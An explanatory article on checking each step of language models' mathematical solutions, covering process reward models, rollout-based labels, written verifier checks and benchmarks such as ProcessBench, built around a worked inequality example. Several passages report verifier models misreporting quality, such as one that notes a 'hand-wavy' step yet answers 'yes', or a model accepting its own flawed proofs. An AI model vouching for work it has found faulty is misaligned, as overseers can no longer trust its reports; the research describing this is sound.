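# Using Test-Time Compute to Check Reasoning Steps and Produce Training and Benchmark Data

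## What checking a reasoning step means

Step checking means judging each part of a written solution separately, rather than only the final answer. Language model developers use it to pick the best of several solutions, to produce training data, and to build and grade benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models. Human experts did the first large rounds of this work, but language models increasingly do it instead. Developers can use more computation when running the models to make their checks longer or repeat them. Most of the research is on mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is correct.

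### One problem, two solutions

For x greater than 0, find the minimum of (x + 1/x)(x + 4/x).

Solution A bounds the two factors one at a time:

- A1. For every positive x, x + 1/x ≥ 2.
- A2. For every positive x, x + 4/x ≥ 4.
- A3. Both factors are positive, so their product is at least 2 × 4 = 8.
- A4. The minimum is therefore 8.

Solution B looks for the best x instead:

- B1. The first factor is smallest at x = 1, the second at x = 2.
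- B2. The product is therefore smallest at the geometric mean of 1 and 2, which is √2.
- B3. At x = √2 the product equals 9.
- B4. The minimum is therefore 9.

The right answer is 9. Multiplying out gives x² + 4/x² + 5. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), the average of nonnegative numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the two means are equal only when the numbers are all equal. So x² + 4/x² is at least 4, and it equals 4 exactly at x = √2. Solution A applies the same inequality correctly to each factor but doesn't account for the equality condition. The first factor equals 2 only at x = 1 and the second equals 4 only at x = 2, so no single x makes the product 8. The product is 10 at both of those points.

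Solution B reaches 9 by a guess. There is a symmetry behind the guess (replacing x by 2/x leaves the product unchanged), but B doesn't state it. If the problem had asked for the minimum of the sum of the two factors, the same guess would again have given x = √2, but the minimum is at x = √2.5, about 1.58.

A program that compares final answers with an answer key correctly rejects A, but it can't identify A4 as the first faulty step. It accepts B even though B's argument has a gap.

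Solutions like B are common. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) collected similar olympiad-level problems, many of which ask for the best constant in an inequality. They scored 29 models twice, once on the answer alone and once on both the answer and the soundness of the steps. Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6.0%. The most common fault was a logical gap, meaning an unsupported claim. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the step judges were also language models. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, so the 6.0% figure is rough.

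Human labels also show that solutions with correct final answers can contain wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models of that year. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Newer models will have different rates, but the rise with difficulty is a reason for caution about using final answers as a proxy for sound reasoning on hard problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that when people use the reasoning itself, for teaching or debugging or to drive a software agent, one bad step can do damage even if the final answer is right.

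### Three standards for a step

Calling a step "correct" can mean any of three things. A step is *true* if what it asserts holds. It is *sufficiently justified* if the problem statement, the earlier steps and any theorem it invokes are enough to establish it. It is *useful* if it brings the solution closer to the right answer. The two solutions show that a step can have one of these properties without having another.

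| Step | True | Sufficiently justified | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2: lower bounds of 2 and 4 | yes | yes | little |
| A3: the product is at least 8 | yes | yes | little |
| A4: the minimum is 8 | no | no | no |
| B1: the factors are smallest at 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B2: the product is smallest at √2 | yes | no | yes |
| B3: the product is 9 at √2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B4: the minimum is 9 | yes | no, it rests on B2 | yes |

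A3 is sound but makes little progress toward the answer, and B2 leads directly to the answer even though it is unsound. The entries under "useful" are the most debatable, since a solver who noticed at A3 that the two equality points differ could still go back and multiply out.

Labelling projects weigh the standards differently. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had labellers mark each step "positive", "neutral" or "negative". A "neutral" step had to be reasonable, appropriate in context and correct, and contain only computations that a reader can verify easily. A "positive" step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were "negative". In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) emphasise justification, and give no credit to a step of the form "X follows from Y" if the solution has not properly established Y. B2 and B4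 fail under that rule.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the field's many overlapping terms and sorts them into four criteria. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the question, valid if it contains no errors, coherent if the earlier steps supply what it presupposes, and useful if it helps to reach the correct answer. The survey stresses that neither validity nor utility implies the other. It also points out that utility is attractive when labels are scarce, because if utility means the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, a developer can estimate it with only an answer key. However, a measure of utility gives no reason to reject B2 in the table.

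### What a label records

Labeling steps requires first deciding where each step ends. Many projects split solutions at blank lines, but models use blank lines inconsistently, so some steps are too short to judge and others contain several deductions. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. Zheng and colleagues had a second model re-divide each finished solution into logically complete paragraphs, and discarded the few solutions whose final answer changed in the process.

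The next decision is how far to label. Many datasets record only the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) represents this label for a solution of T steps as a number j between 1 and T + 1, where j is the position of the first wrong step and T + 1 means that there is none. Solution A gets j = 4. Solution B gets j = 2 if the instructions require each step to be justified, and j = 5 (no error) if they require only that each statement be true.

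Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first error, to limit the labelling work and to make a fairer comparison with models that learn only from final answers. Step labels already give more information than final answers, and labelling beyond the first error would have increased that advantage. Zheng and colleagues give a third reason for stopping there, that correctness becomes ambiguous after an error. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 when x is 3, the later algebra may follow every rule but still use the wrong number.

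Suppose Solution A went on for two more steps:

- A5. Three times the product therefore has minimum 24.
- A6. The product grows without limit as x approaches 0.

A5 is a valid deduction from a false premise. A6 is true and does not depend on A4. A first-error label does not cover either step. Pandit and colleagues label every step, and they do not follow the examiners' practice of "error carried forward", which gives credit for correct work based on a wrong intermediate result. They mark a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, so A5 is wrong but A6 can still be right.

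*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scheme. Each step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. The paper calls a step with a fault of its own a "native error", and a step that is valid in itself but has a faulty premise an "accumulation error". Under this scheme, A4 is a native error, A5 is an accumulation error, and A6 is correct. Unlike the other schemes, this one requires a model to find the premises first, and a missed premise can hide an inherited error.

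The choice of convention depends on the use. The first error is enough to reject a proof, but repairing it requires knowing which later steps still hold, and a first-error label doesn't provide that information. None of these labels by itself distinguishes a fatal error such as A4 from a recoverable one such as B2, which a single line of algebra would fix. A verifier that follows one convention will seem to make mistakes on data that follows another, so it is worth checking for a mismatch before concluding that the verifier is wrong.

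### Verifiers

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a step or a whole solution is correct. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) divides verifiers into outcome-level ones, which check only the result, and process-level ones, which also check the steps leading to it.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to judge each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues' PRM reads a solution in a single pass and outputs, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the solution's score, which is an estimate of the chance that every step is correct. A ten-step solution with 0.95 on each step scores about 0.60, and longer solutions score lower at the same probability per step.

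A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On A4, it might note that the two bounds need different values of x, and then reject the step. Lee and Hockenmaier reserve the term for models that write a rationale and then compute a numeric score from it, and they call an ordinary language model with a checking prompt a "critic". Pandit and colleagues use the term for any language model that verifies in words, which is a more useful definition.

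The difference between the two designs matters because it affects whether we can vary test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it runs rather than during training. A PRM of the kind just described uses a fixed amount for each solution. The amount a generative verifier uses can vary, because it can write anywhere from a hundred words to several thousand about a step, and we can run it once or thirty times.

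### Scoring a verifier

Two rates describe how a verifier behaves. The pass rate on correct work is the share of correct steps it accepts, and the catch rate is the share of flawed steps it rejects. Many papers call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Both also apply to whole solutions, which under the strict rule count as flawed if any step is flawed.

When flawed steps are rare, a verifier can have high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, while catching few of them. If 900 of 1,000 steps are correct, a verifier that accepts every step has 90% accuracy but finds none of the 100 errors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also misleading if correct steps count as the positive class, because this verifier would score about 95%.

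Balanced F1 avoids this. It is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

balanced F1 = 2 × pass rate × catch rate / (pass rate + catch rate)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a verifier with a low catch rate scores low however much correct work it accepts. Zheng and colleagues call the measure F1. Three imaginary verifiers compare as follows on the same 1,000 steps.

| Verifier | Pass rate on correct work | Catch rate | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
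|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Examines each step | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.4% |

By accuracy the first verifier beats the third.

Real models come close to the first row. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, accepted 99.1% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 2.1% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 4.1%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It accepted only 1.5% of the correct solutions and located the error in 32.4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 2.8%. Its score on flawed solutions is well below 100% because ProcessBench gives credit only for naming the right step, which is harder than rejecting the solution.

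Balanced F1 doesn't measure what share of the accepted steps are wrong, which a pipeline builder needs to know. That share depends on how many of the steps being checked are flawed. The third verifier in the table accepts 765 correct steps and 20 flawed ones, so about 2.5% of the steps it accepts are wrong. If it checked 1,000 steps of which only half were correct, as may happen on harder problems, it would accept 425 correct steps and 100 flawed ones. About 19% of the accepted steps would then be wrong, even though its balanced F1 would be the same.

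False alarms also add up over a long solution, so a high pass rate for correct steps can still mean a low pass rate for correct solutions. If the same verifier, which passes 85% of correct steps, judged each step independently, a correct ten-step solution would pass all ten checks only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). Verdicts on neighbouring steps are probably not independent, so the true figure may be higher.

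### The first large sets of human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's work from 2023, is the best-known early test of step labels. The researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and paid people to label the steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in them.

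The researchers then tested the trained PRM on 500 held-out MATH problems. For each problem, the PRM chose the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer among the samples. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was not well controlled, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. In a more controlled experiment with smaller models and identical training data, step labels again gave better results. Human labels for that experiment would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels instead, an early case of a verifier replacing human labelers.

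The test scored only final answers, so it shows only that step labels help a model choose solutions with correct answers. Measuring how many flawed steps the PRM would catch requires a test set that records where the flaws are.

The Qwen team at Alibaba built ProcessBench for that purpose. Each of its 3,400 cases consists of a problem, a solution in numbered steps, and a label that the verifier has to output. The label is the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The problems range from grade school to olympiad level, and twelve open models wrote the solutions, so a verifier cannot succeed by learning one model's habits. The team also balanced solutions with right and wrong final answers before annotation. The annotators' instructions listed four typical kinds of error: mathematical, logical, conceptual, and errors of completeness, such as a missing justification.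 A4 would count as a logical error and B2 most naturally as one of completeness.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. Three of them read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. If no three did, the team dropped the solution, which happened about 30% of the time. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed only 47.8% of the time. The dropped solutions may well include the hardest ones, a bias that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so verifiers probably score somewhat higher on ProcessBench than they would on all the solutions that models write.

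### Why developers want to replace human labels

The most obvious reason is the cost of human annotation. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, a pilot found that annotating one item took about ten minutes, and the researchers paid 2 US dollars per item. That is affordable for a test set but much less so for training data. Harder material costs far more to annotate. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours of expert labour for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person.

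Checking by hand takes a lot of work outside mathematics too. *OSReward* (2026) tests verifiers of software agents that operate a computer. Three annotators independently judged each recording and wrote down their reasons, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. All six annotators were computer science graduate students who had first spent time using the applications.

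People with the right training are also scarce, and training is not enough for sufficiently hard problems. The ProcessBench annotators only had to find mistakes in existing solutions, but many hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, and they became slower and less accurate. The team then gave them reference solutions.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for process reward models, and reports that automatically generated labels can still fall short of human ones. The remedy that worked for ProcessBench depends on giving the grader a reference solution, and none exists for a proof of a result that nobody has proved before.

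## Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

Full reference solutions are scarce for hard problems, but many problems come with a known final answer. The first widely used substitute for human step labels needs only that answer. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach the known answer. If the model often gets the right answer, the step gets a good label.

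### From rollouts to labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that most later work follows. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label step i, they keep steps 1 to i and sample N rollouts, which are completions of the partial solution, from a completing model. If K of the N rollouts end at the answer in the key, then:

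- soft label = K/N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Two successes in eight rollouts give a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

Both labels depend on p, the probability that a single rollout from this point succeeds. The soft label estimates p directly, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.18 when p is 0.5 and N is 8. The hard label equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the completing model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the hard label marks that step correct 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64, so more rollouts make the check more lenient. A correct step in a difficult problem may also have p = 0.1, and neither label can then distinguish it from the wrong step, however many rollouts are used.

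Wang and colleagues encountered this leniency when they compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels based on four rollouts were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

They then labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained a PRM on the hard labels. When choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem, written by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the PRM was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the most common answer. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled set, but the comparison favoured it because its dataset was four times as large and came from models like the ones under test, whereas the human labels covered GPT-4's solutions. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still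 used.

### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution with N = 8 takes 10 × 8 = 80 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that avoids most of these rollouts by searching only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half.

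Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error in step 7. Some rollouts from the end of step 5 succeed, so the error must be in steps 6 to 10. None from the end of step 7 succeeds, so it must be in step 6 or 7. Some from the end of step 6 succeed, so it is in step 7. This search took three cuts, or 24 rollouts. Errors in other positions take three or four cuts, so the search needs 24 or 32 rollouts instead of 80. In general, the number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

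Luo and colleagues state that their search relies on rollouts giving no false positives or negatives. If all eight rollouts from the middle of a correct but difficult argument fail, the search moves to the first half and never checks the second. Labelling every step would expose the contradiction, because some rollouts from a later step would succeed after all those from an earlier step had failed. To reduce such errors, the team left out questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

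OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, and any rollout that ended in a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. With the same amount of compute, the team collected 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 when labelling every step. Binary search reduces the work by a factor of about three in the ten-step example, so most of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing rollouts.

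The effect on final answers was much smaller. Luo and colleagues had a Gemini Pro model write 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and used their PRM to weight the votes. This raised accuracy from 51% to 69.4%, but an unweighted vote already gave 67.2%, and weighting by a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

### Rollout labels for Solutions A and B

Here is how the method might treat the two solutions to the minimum problem, whose correct answer is 9. The counts are invented, with N = 8 and a completing model of moderate ability.

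| Step | Sufficiently justified | Rollouts ending at 9 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: first factor at least 2 | yes | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| A2: second factor at least 4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3: product at least 8 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A4: minimum is 8 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1: factors smallest at 1 and 2 | yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B2: product smallest at √2 | no | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B3: product is 9 at √2 | yes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
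| B4: minimum is 9 | no, it rests on B2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

After A2, the obvious next move is to multiply the two bounds, and a model that does this gets a final answer of 8. The labels therefore place the first error at A2, although that step is true and justified and the error is at A4. B2 gets a perfect score because substituting √2 gives 9, whether or not anyone has justified choosing √2.

Many pipelines would not run rollouts on B. OmegaPRM searches for errors only in solutions with wrong answers. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered 80 rollouts per solution too many for solutions with right answers. They use these solutions as positive examples without checking the steps, if the model usually solves the problem.

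A stronger completing model continuing from A3 might detect that the two bounds need different values of x, multiply out and reach 9. A1 to A3 would then get the right labels. But the model might also retract A4 and reach 9, in which case A4 would pass too. B2's label would not change. The chance of success from a step depends on which model continues from it, even though the step's correctness does not. In reinforcement learning, that chance is called the value of a state, which here is the partial solution. Math-Shepherd measures this value with rollouts and uses the result as a label of correctness.

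Ding and colleagues ran four small open models on ProcessBench, where human labels mark the first wrong step, and found that rollouts sometimes placed that step too early and sometimes too late. Rollouts placed it too early mostly on problems that the completing model seldom solved. For the stronger of the two models they examined most closely, rollouts placed it too late mostly on problems the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake.

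Using a larger model to complete the solutions does not reliably make the labels more accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K. The hard labels matched the human labels 61% to 67% of the time. The largest model, a general one with 32 billion parameters, scored 63%, and a mathematical model with 1.5 billion scored 66%. All seven scored far below Math-Shepherd's 86%, probably in part because the problems were harder.

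### Rollouts, a model judge and human labels

The Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, made the most informative comparison of label sources. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step directly. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. They then measured each PRM's balanced F1 for locating the first error on ProcessBench. In a second test, each PRM picked one of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks, and the choice was scored only on its final answer.

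| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four parts | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels gave the best error detection on grade-school problems but by far the worst on olympiad-level ones. Human labels gave the best results overall, with less than a third of the data. Ranking the three PRMs by final-answer accuracy reverses their ranking by average F1, but the differences in accuracy are small, and all three did worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%).

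Zhang and colleagues blame the reversal on solutions like B. A test that counts only answers penalizes a PRM for rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning, but not for overlooking the fault. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%.

The team then kept only the roughly 40% of the 860,000 solutions for which the rollouts and the model judge gave the same location for the first error. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In this experiment, adding rollouts to the judge reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve accuracy.

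A larger run suggests that the rollouts did contribute information. The filter kept 1.5 million of three million samples, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on those reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with only 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. The new PRM also located the error in 56.0% of the 259 solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The team did not train a PRM on the judge's labels alone at this scale, so the size of the rollouts' contribution is unknown.

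Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, although there was little difference before it. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better, 70.1% to 63.3%, on a small test of their own. Treating a step as wrong only when all eight rollouts failed worked better than any stricter threshold. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that the least reliable positive labels are those with few successful rollouts. Together, the results suggest discarding a step with one success in eight rather than relabelling it as wrong.

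Other filters require different models to agree. *Athena* (2025) keeps a label only if a weak and a strong completing model agree on it. This should remove incorrect steps that only the strong model can repair, and correct steps from which only the strong model can finish the solution. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) requires several models to agree on the location of the error. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compares each step's rollout score with the previous step's, then checks for agreement with a judge, and discards about 51% of its data.

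The labels can also be corrected. Xie and colleagues have a judge read each successful rollout and count it as a failure if it succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question. This raised label accuracy to between 67% and 71%. A PRM trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. Further rounds, which replaced doubtful labels with the PRM's own confident predictions, raised the score to 57.4.

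Ding and colleagues run rollouts without a judge, mainly on problems the model usually solves, and soften the labels just before the apparent error, where labels are most often wrong. Their F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1, and with 197,000 samples their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. So rollout labels can produce a competitive error detector if the builder chooses the problems carefully. This is harder when the model can barely solve the problems.

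### When the chance of success is the quantity wanted

Value is a sensible thing to measure when the user needs only a correct answer. In that case, a search program should drop A2 and keep B2.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, go further and propose rewarding progress, meaning the value after a step minus the value before it. They argue that process rewards should not mainly measure correctness, because a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on its way to an answer. With the invented counts above, A2 scores 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 and B2 scores 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The subtraction matters when a search compares steps from different partial solutions. By value alone, a step that lowers a high chance of success by 0.05 can outrank one that raises a low chance by 0.20.

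A completing model that succeeds from every step, or fails from every step, assigns almost no progress to any of them. The completing model can work well even if it is weaker than the model being guided. In tests with Gemma 2 models, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with a reward model trained on final answers.

*DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined value and correctness. It trained one PRM on PRM800K's correctness labels and another on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which estimate value. The two models scored 57.5 and 25.3 on ProcessBench, and multiplying their outputs gave 63.0. A single model trained to predict both quantities reached 65.5. The rollout labels therefore improved error detection when combined with correctness labels, although they are weak at it by themselves.

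Researchers still use rollout labels to train PRMs, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses them as the baseline for a new labelling method. But much recent work explicitly uses rollouts to estimate value, the expected outcome from a partial solution. *ReST-RL* (2025) criticises Math-Shepherd for treating an expected outcome as the correctness of a single step, and trains a value model on rollouts to guide search. *KARL* (2026) does something similar for agents that look up information. A small model predicts the chance of success from an unfinished run, and the agent takes the candidate step with the highest prediction.

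Such a search depends on accurate predictions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search used more computation than picking the best of several finished solutions and was no more accurate. The PRM's scores tracked the chance of success poorly and were least reliable early in a solution, where accurate scores would help a search most. However, Chen and colleagues found that tree search was the best method when computation was plentiful.

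The other main use is credit assignment, or working out which parts of a solution deserve the reward during reinforcement learning. The usual method rewards a whole solution for its final answer, even if the answer was a lucky guess. To measure how often luck is involved, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, removed the last 10% of the reasoning from solutions with right answers and had the model finish them again. For short solutions to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings reached the right answer.

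The NVIDIA team then trained models with the average result of eight such endings as the reward, which roughly doubled the computation spent on generating solutions. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, compared with 91.5% under the usual method. Sampling eight times as many ordinary solutions gave only 91.9%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. However, the team picked each run's best checkpoint by its AIME scores, which inflates all these figures. The method penalises lucky endings, but it would still give B full reward because every continuation from B2 reaches 9.

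Cutting the reasoning at 25% or earlier made the model worse than before training. So little of the solution remained that the rollouts mostly measured how hard the problem was.

For agents, even restarting from the middle is difficult. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, points out that feeding the earlier text back to a model does not restore the outside world. If an agent has deleted a file, the file must be restored before a rollout can start from a point before the deletion. Otherwise the comparison can make a helpful step look harmful, or the reverse.

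### Choosing rollout labels

Rollouts are a good choice when an answer key exists and the purpose is to guide a search or assign credit. The completing model should be able to solve the problems only some of the time, because otherwise nearly every step gets the same label. Scores from a PRM trained on rollout labels also need different handling from those of a PRM trained on correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that a finished solution should get the score of its last step, not the product of all its step scores, since each score already accounts for the steps before it.

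Rollout labels are better as a filter on a model judge's labels than as the only source of labels when a reader will rely on the steps themselves. The judge has to catch steps like B2, because the rollouts will mark them as correct.

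## Having a model write out its check of each step

The judge that has to catch B2 is usually a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning. This lets the model do the calculations that expose a fault, such as trying a value of x, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Both training and the wording of the prompt make a large difference.

### From a number to a written check

There are three common ways to get a score for step t from a language model:

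- A number-only PRM maps the problem and steps 1 to t directly to a number between 0 and 1.
- A yes-or-no PRM answers with one word. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes", or P(Yes | problem, steps 1 to t).
- A generative PRM writes an analysis of each step before answering. Its score is P(Yes | problem, steps 1 to t, analyses 1 to t).

The yes-or-no design gives the model no more computation before its verdict than the number-only one. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. Writing an analysis of several hundred tokens first gives it far more computation before the verdict and lets it build on its intermediate results.

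Zhao and colleagues trained their verifier, GenPRM, to write an analysis and a short program for each step, and trained a yes-or-no version on the same examples for comparison. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM reached an average balanced F1 of 75.2 with one check per step, compared with 60.0 for the yes-or-no version. Most of the gain came from finding errors in flawed solutions. On the Omni-MATH part, GenPRM located the error in 63.5% of flawed solutions, compared with 45.5% for the yes-or-no version, and accepted 77.4% of correct solutions, compared with 72.6%.

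In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain with human labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained to write analyses of steps from PRM800K, scored 65.2, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the same dataset to output only a number. Further training to favour analyses that reached the right verdict raised the score to 70.4. The model's two scores average ten checks per step, so repetition may explain part of the gap.

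Writing out the checks takes more computation than using a number-only PRM, which writes no text. GenPRM writes about 345 tokens per step and 2,800 per solution on MATH problems, and about 4,900 per solution on Minerva Math, a set of harder science problems.

### What goes into the prompt and how to read the verdict

A typical prompt contains the problem, the numbered steps, and instructions for checking them. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had a model critique each step, end each critique with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format that a program can extract, and stop at the first wrong step.

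The instructions can also specify what to check. The analyses in She et al. cover the earlier steps and the current step's purpose, data source, consistency with what came before, and calculations. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies generative PRMs to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where the verifier must also check that the retrieved passages support the step.

Developers should also state the labelling convention in the prompt. For example, the prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes Hard2Verify's rule for labelling steps that rest on an earlier error.

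The conversation in which the solution was written is better left out of the checker's prompt. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model tended to accept its own flawed argument if it wrote and checked the proof in one session. When the check was moved to a separate call, the same model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. The paper gives no error rates for this.

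*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so they did little to show which accepted proofs were sound. Critiques by a different model were more informative and would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

To turn a finished check into a score, Khalifa and colleagues append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compute

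score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the score is 0.90. In practice the scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank the solutions that a verifier accepts. Averaging the scores of several checks gives a finer scale.

### A check that succeeds and a check that fails

Solution A claimed that (x + 1/x)(x + 4/x) has a minimum of 8. Here is an invented check that finds the error:

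- A1: By AM-GM, x + 1/x is at least 2√(x · 1/x) = 2. Correct.
- A2: In the same way, x + 4/x is at least 2√4 = 4. Correct.
- A3: Both factors are positive, so the lower bounds multiply. Correct.
- A4: For 8 to be the minimum, some x must make the product exactly 8, so both factors must reach their bounds at the same x. The first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 2. At x = 1 the product is 2 × 5 = 10. Incorrect.

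Another check might agree up to A3 and then go wrong:

- A4: By A3 the product is never below 8. AM-GM holds with equality for a suitable x, so the bound is attained and the minimum is 8. Correct.

The second check repeats the solution's mistake of overlooking that the two factors need different values of x, although it mentions equality and looks as careful as the first. The first check works out what A4 would require and tests it with a number. A longer version of the second check would help only if it included such a test.

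A verifier can also point out a problem and still accept the solution. Khalifa and colleagues show an example in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, checked a geometry solution. The model wrote that one step's symmetry argument was "a bit hand-wavy" and questioned several other steps. It then wrote that the solution probably had gaps but reached the correct answer, and ended with "yes". A verifier that reasons this way would accept Solution B.

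### ThinkPRM: training on a thousand good checks

A model that reasons well can still be a poor verifier without further training. Khalifa and colleagues found that such models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B failed to give a usable verdict in 13% to 19% of cases. Its accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

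To fix this, the team trained a family of verifiers, ThinkPRM, on a small set of good checks. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it gave a verdict on every step in the right format, every verdict matched the human label, and the check was at most 4,096 tokens long. About 20% of the checks met the format and label conditions, so the team needed about 5,000 attempts to get 1,000 checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

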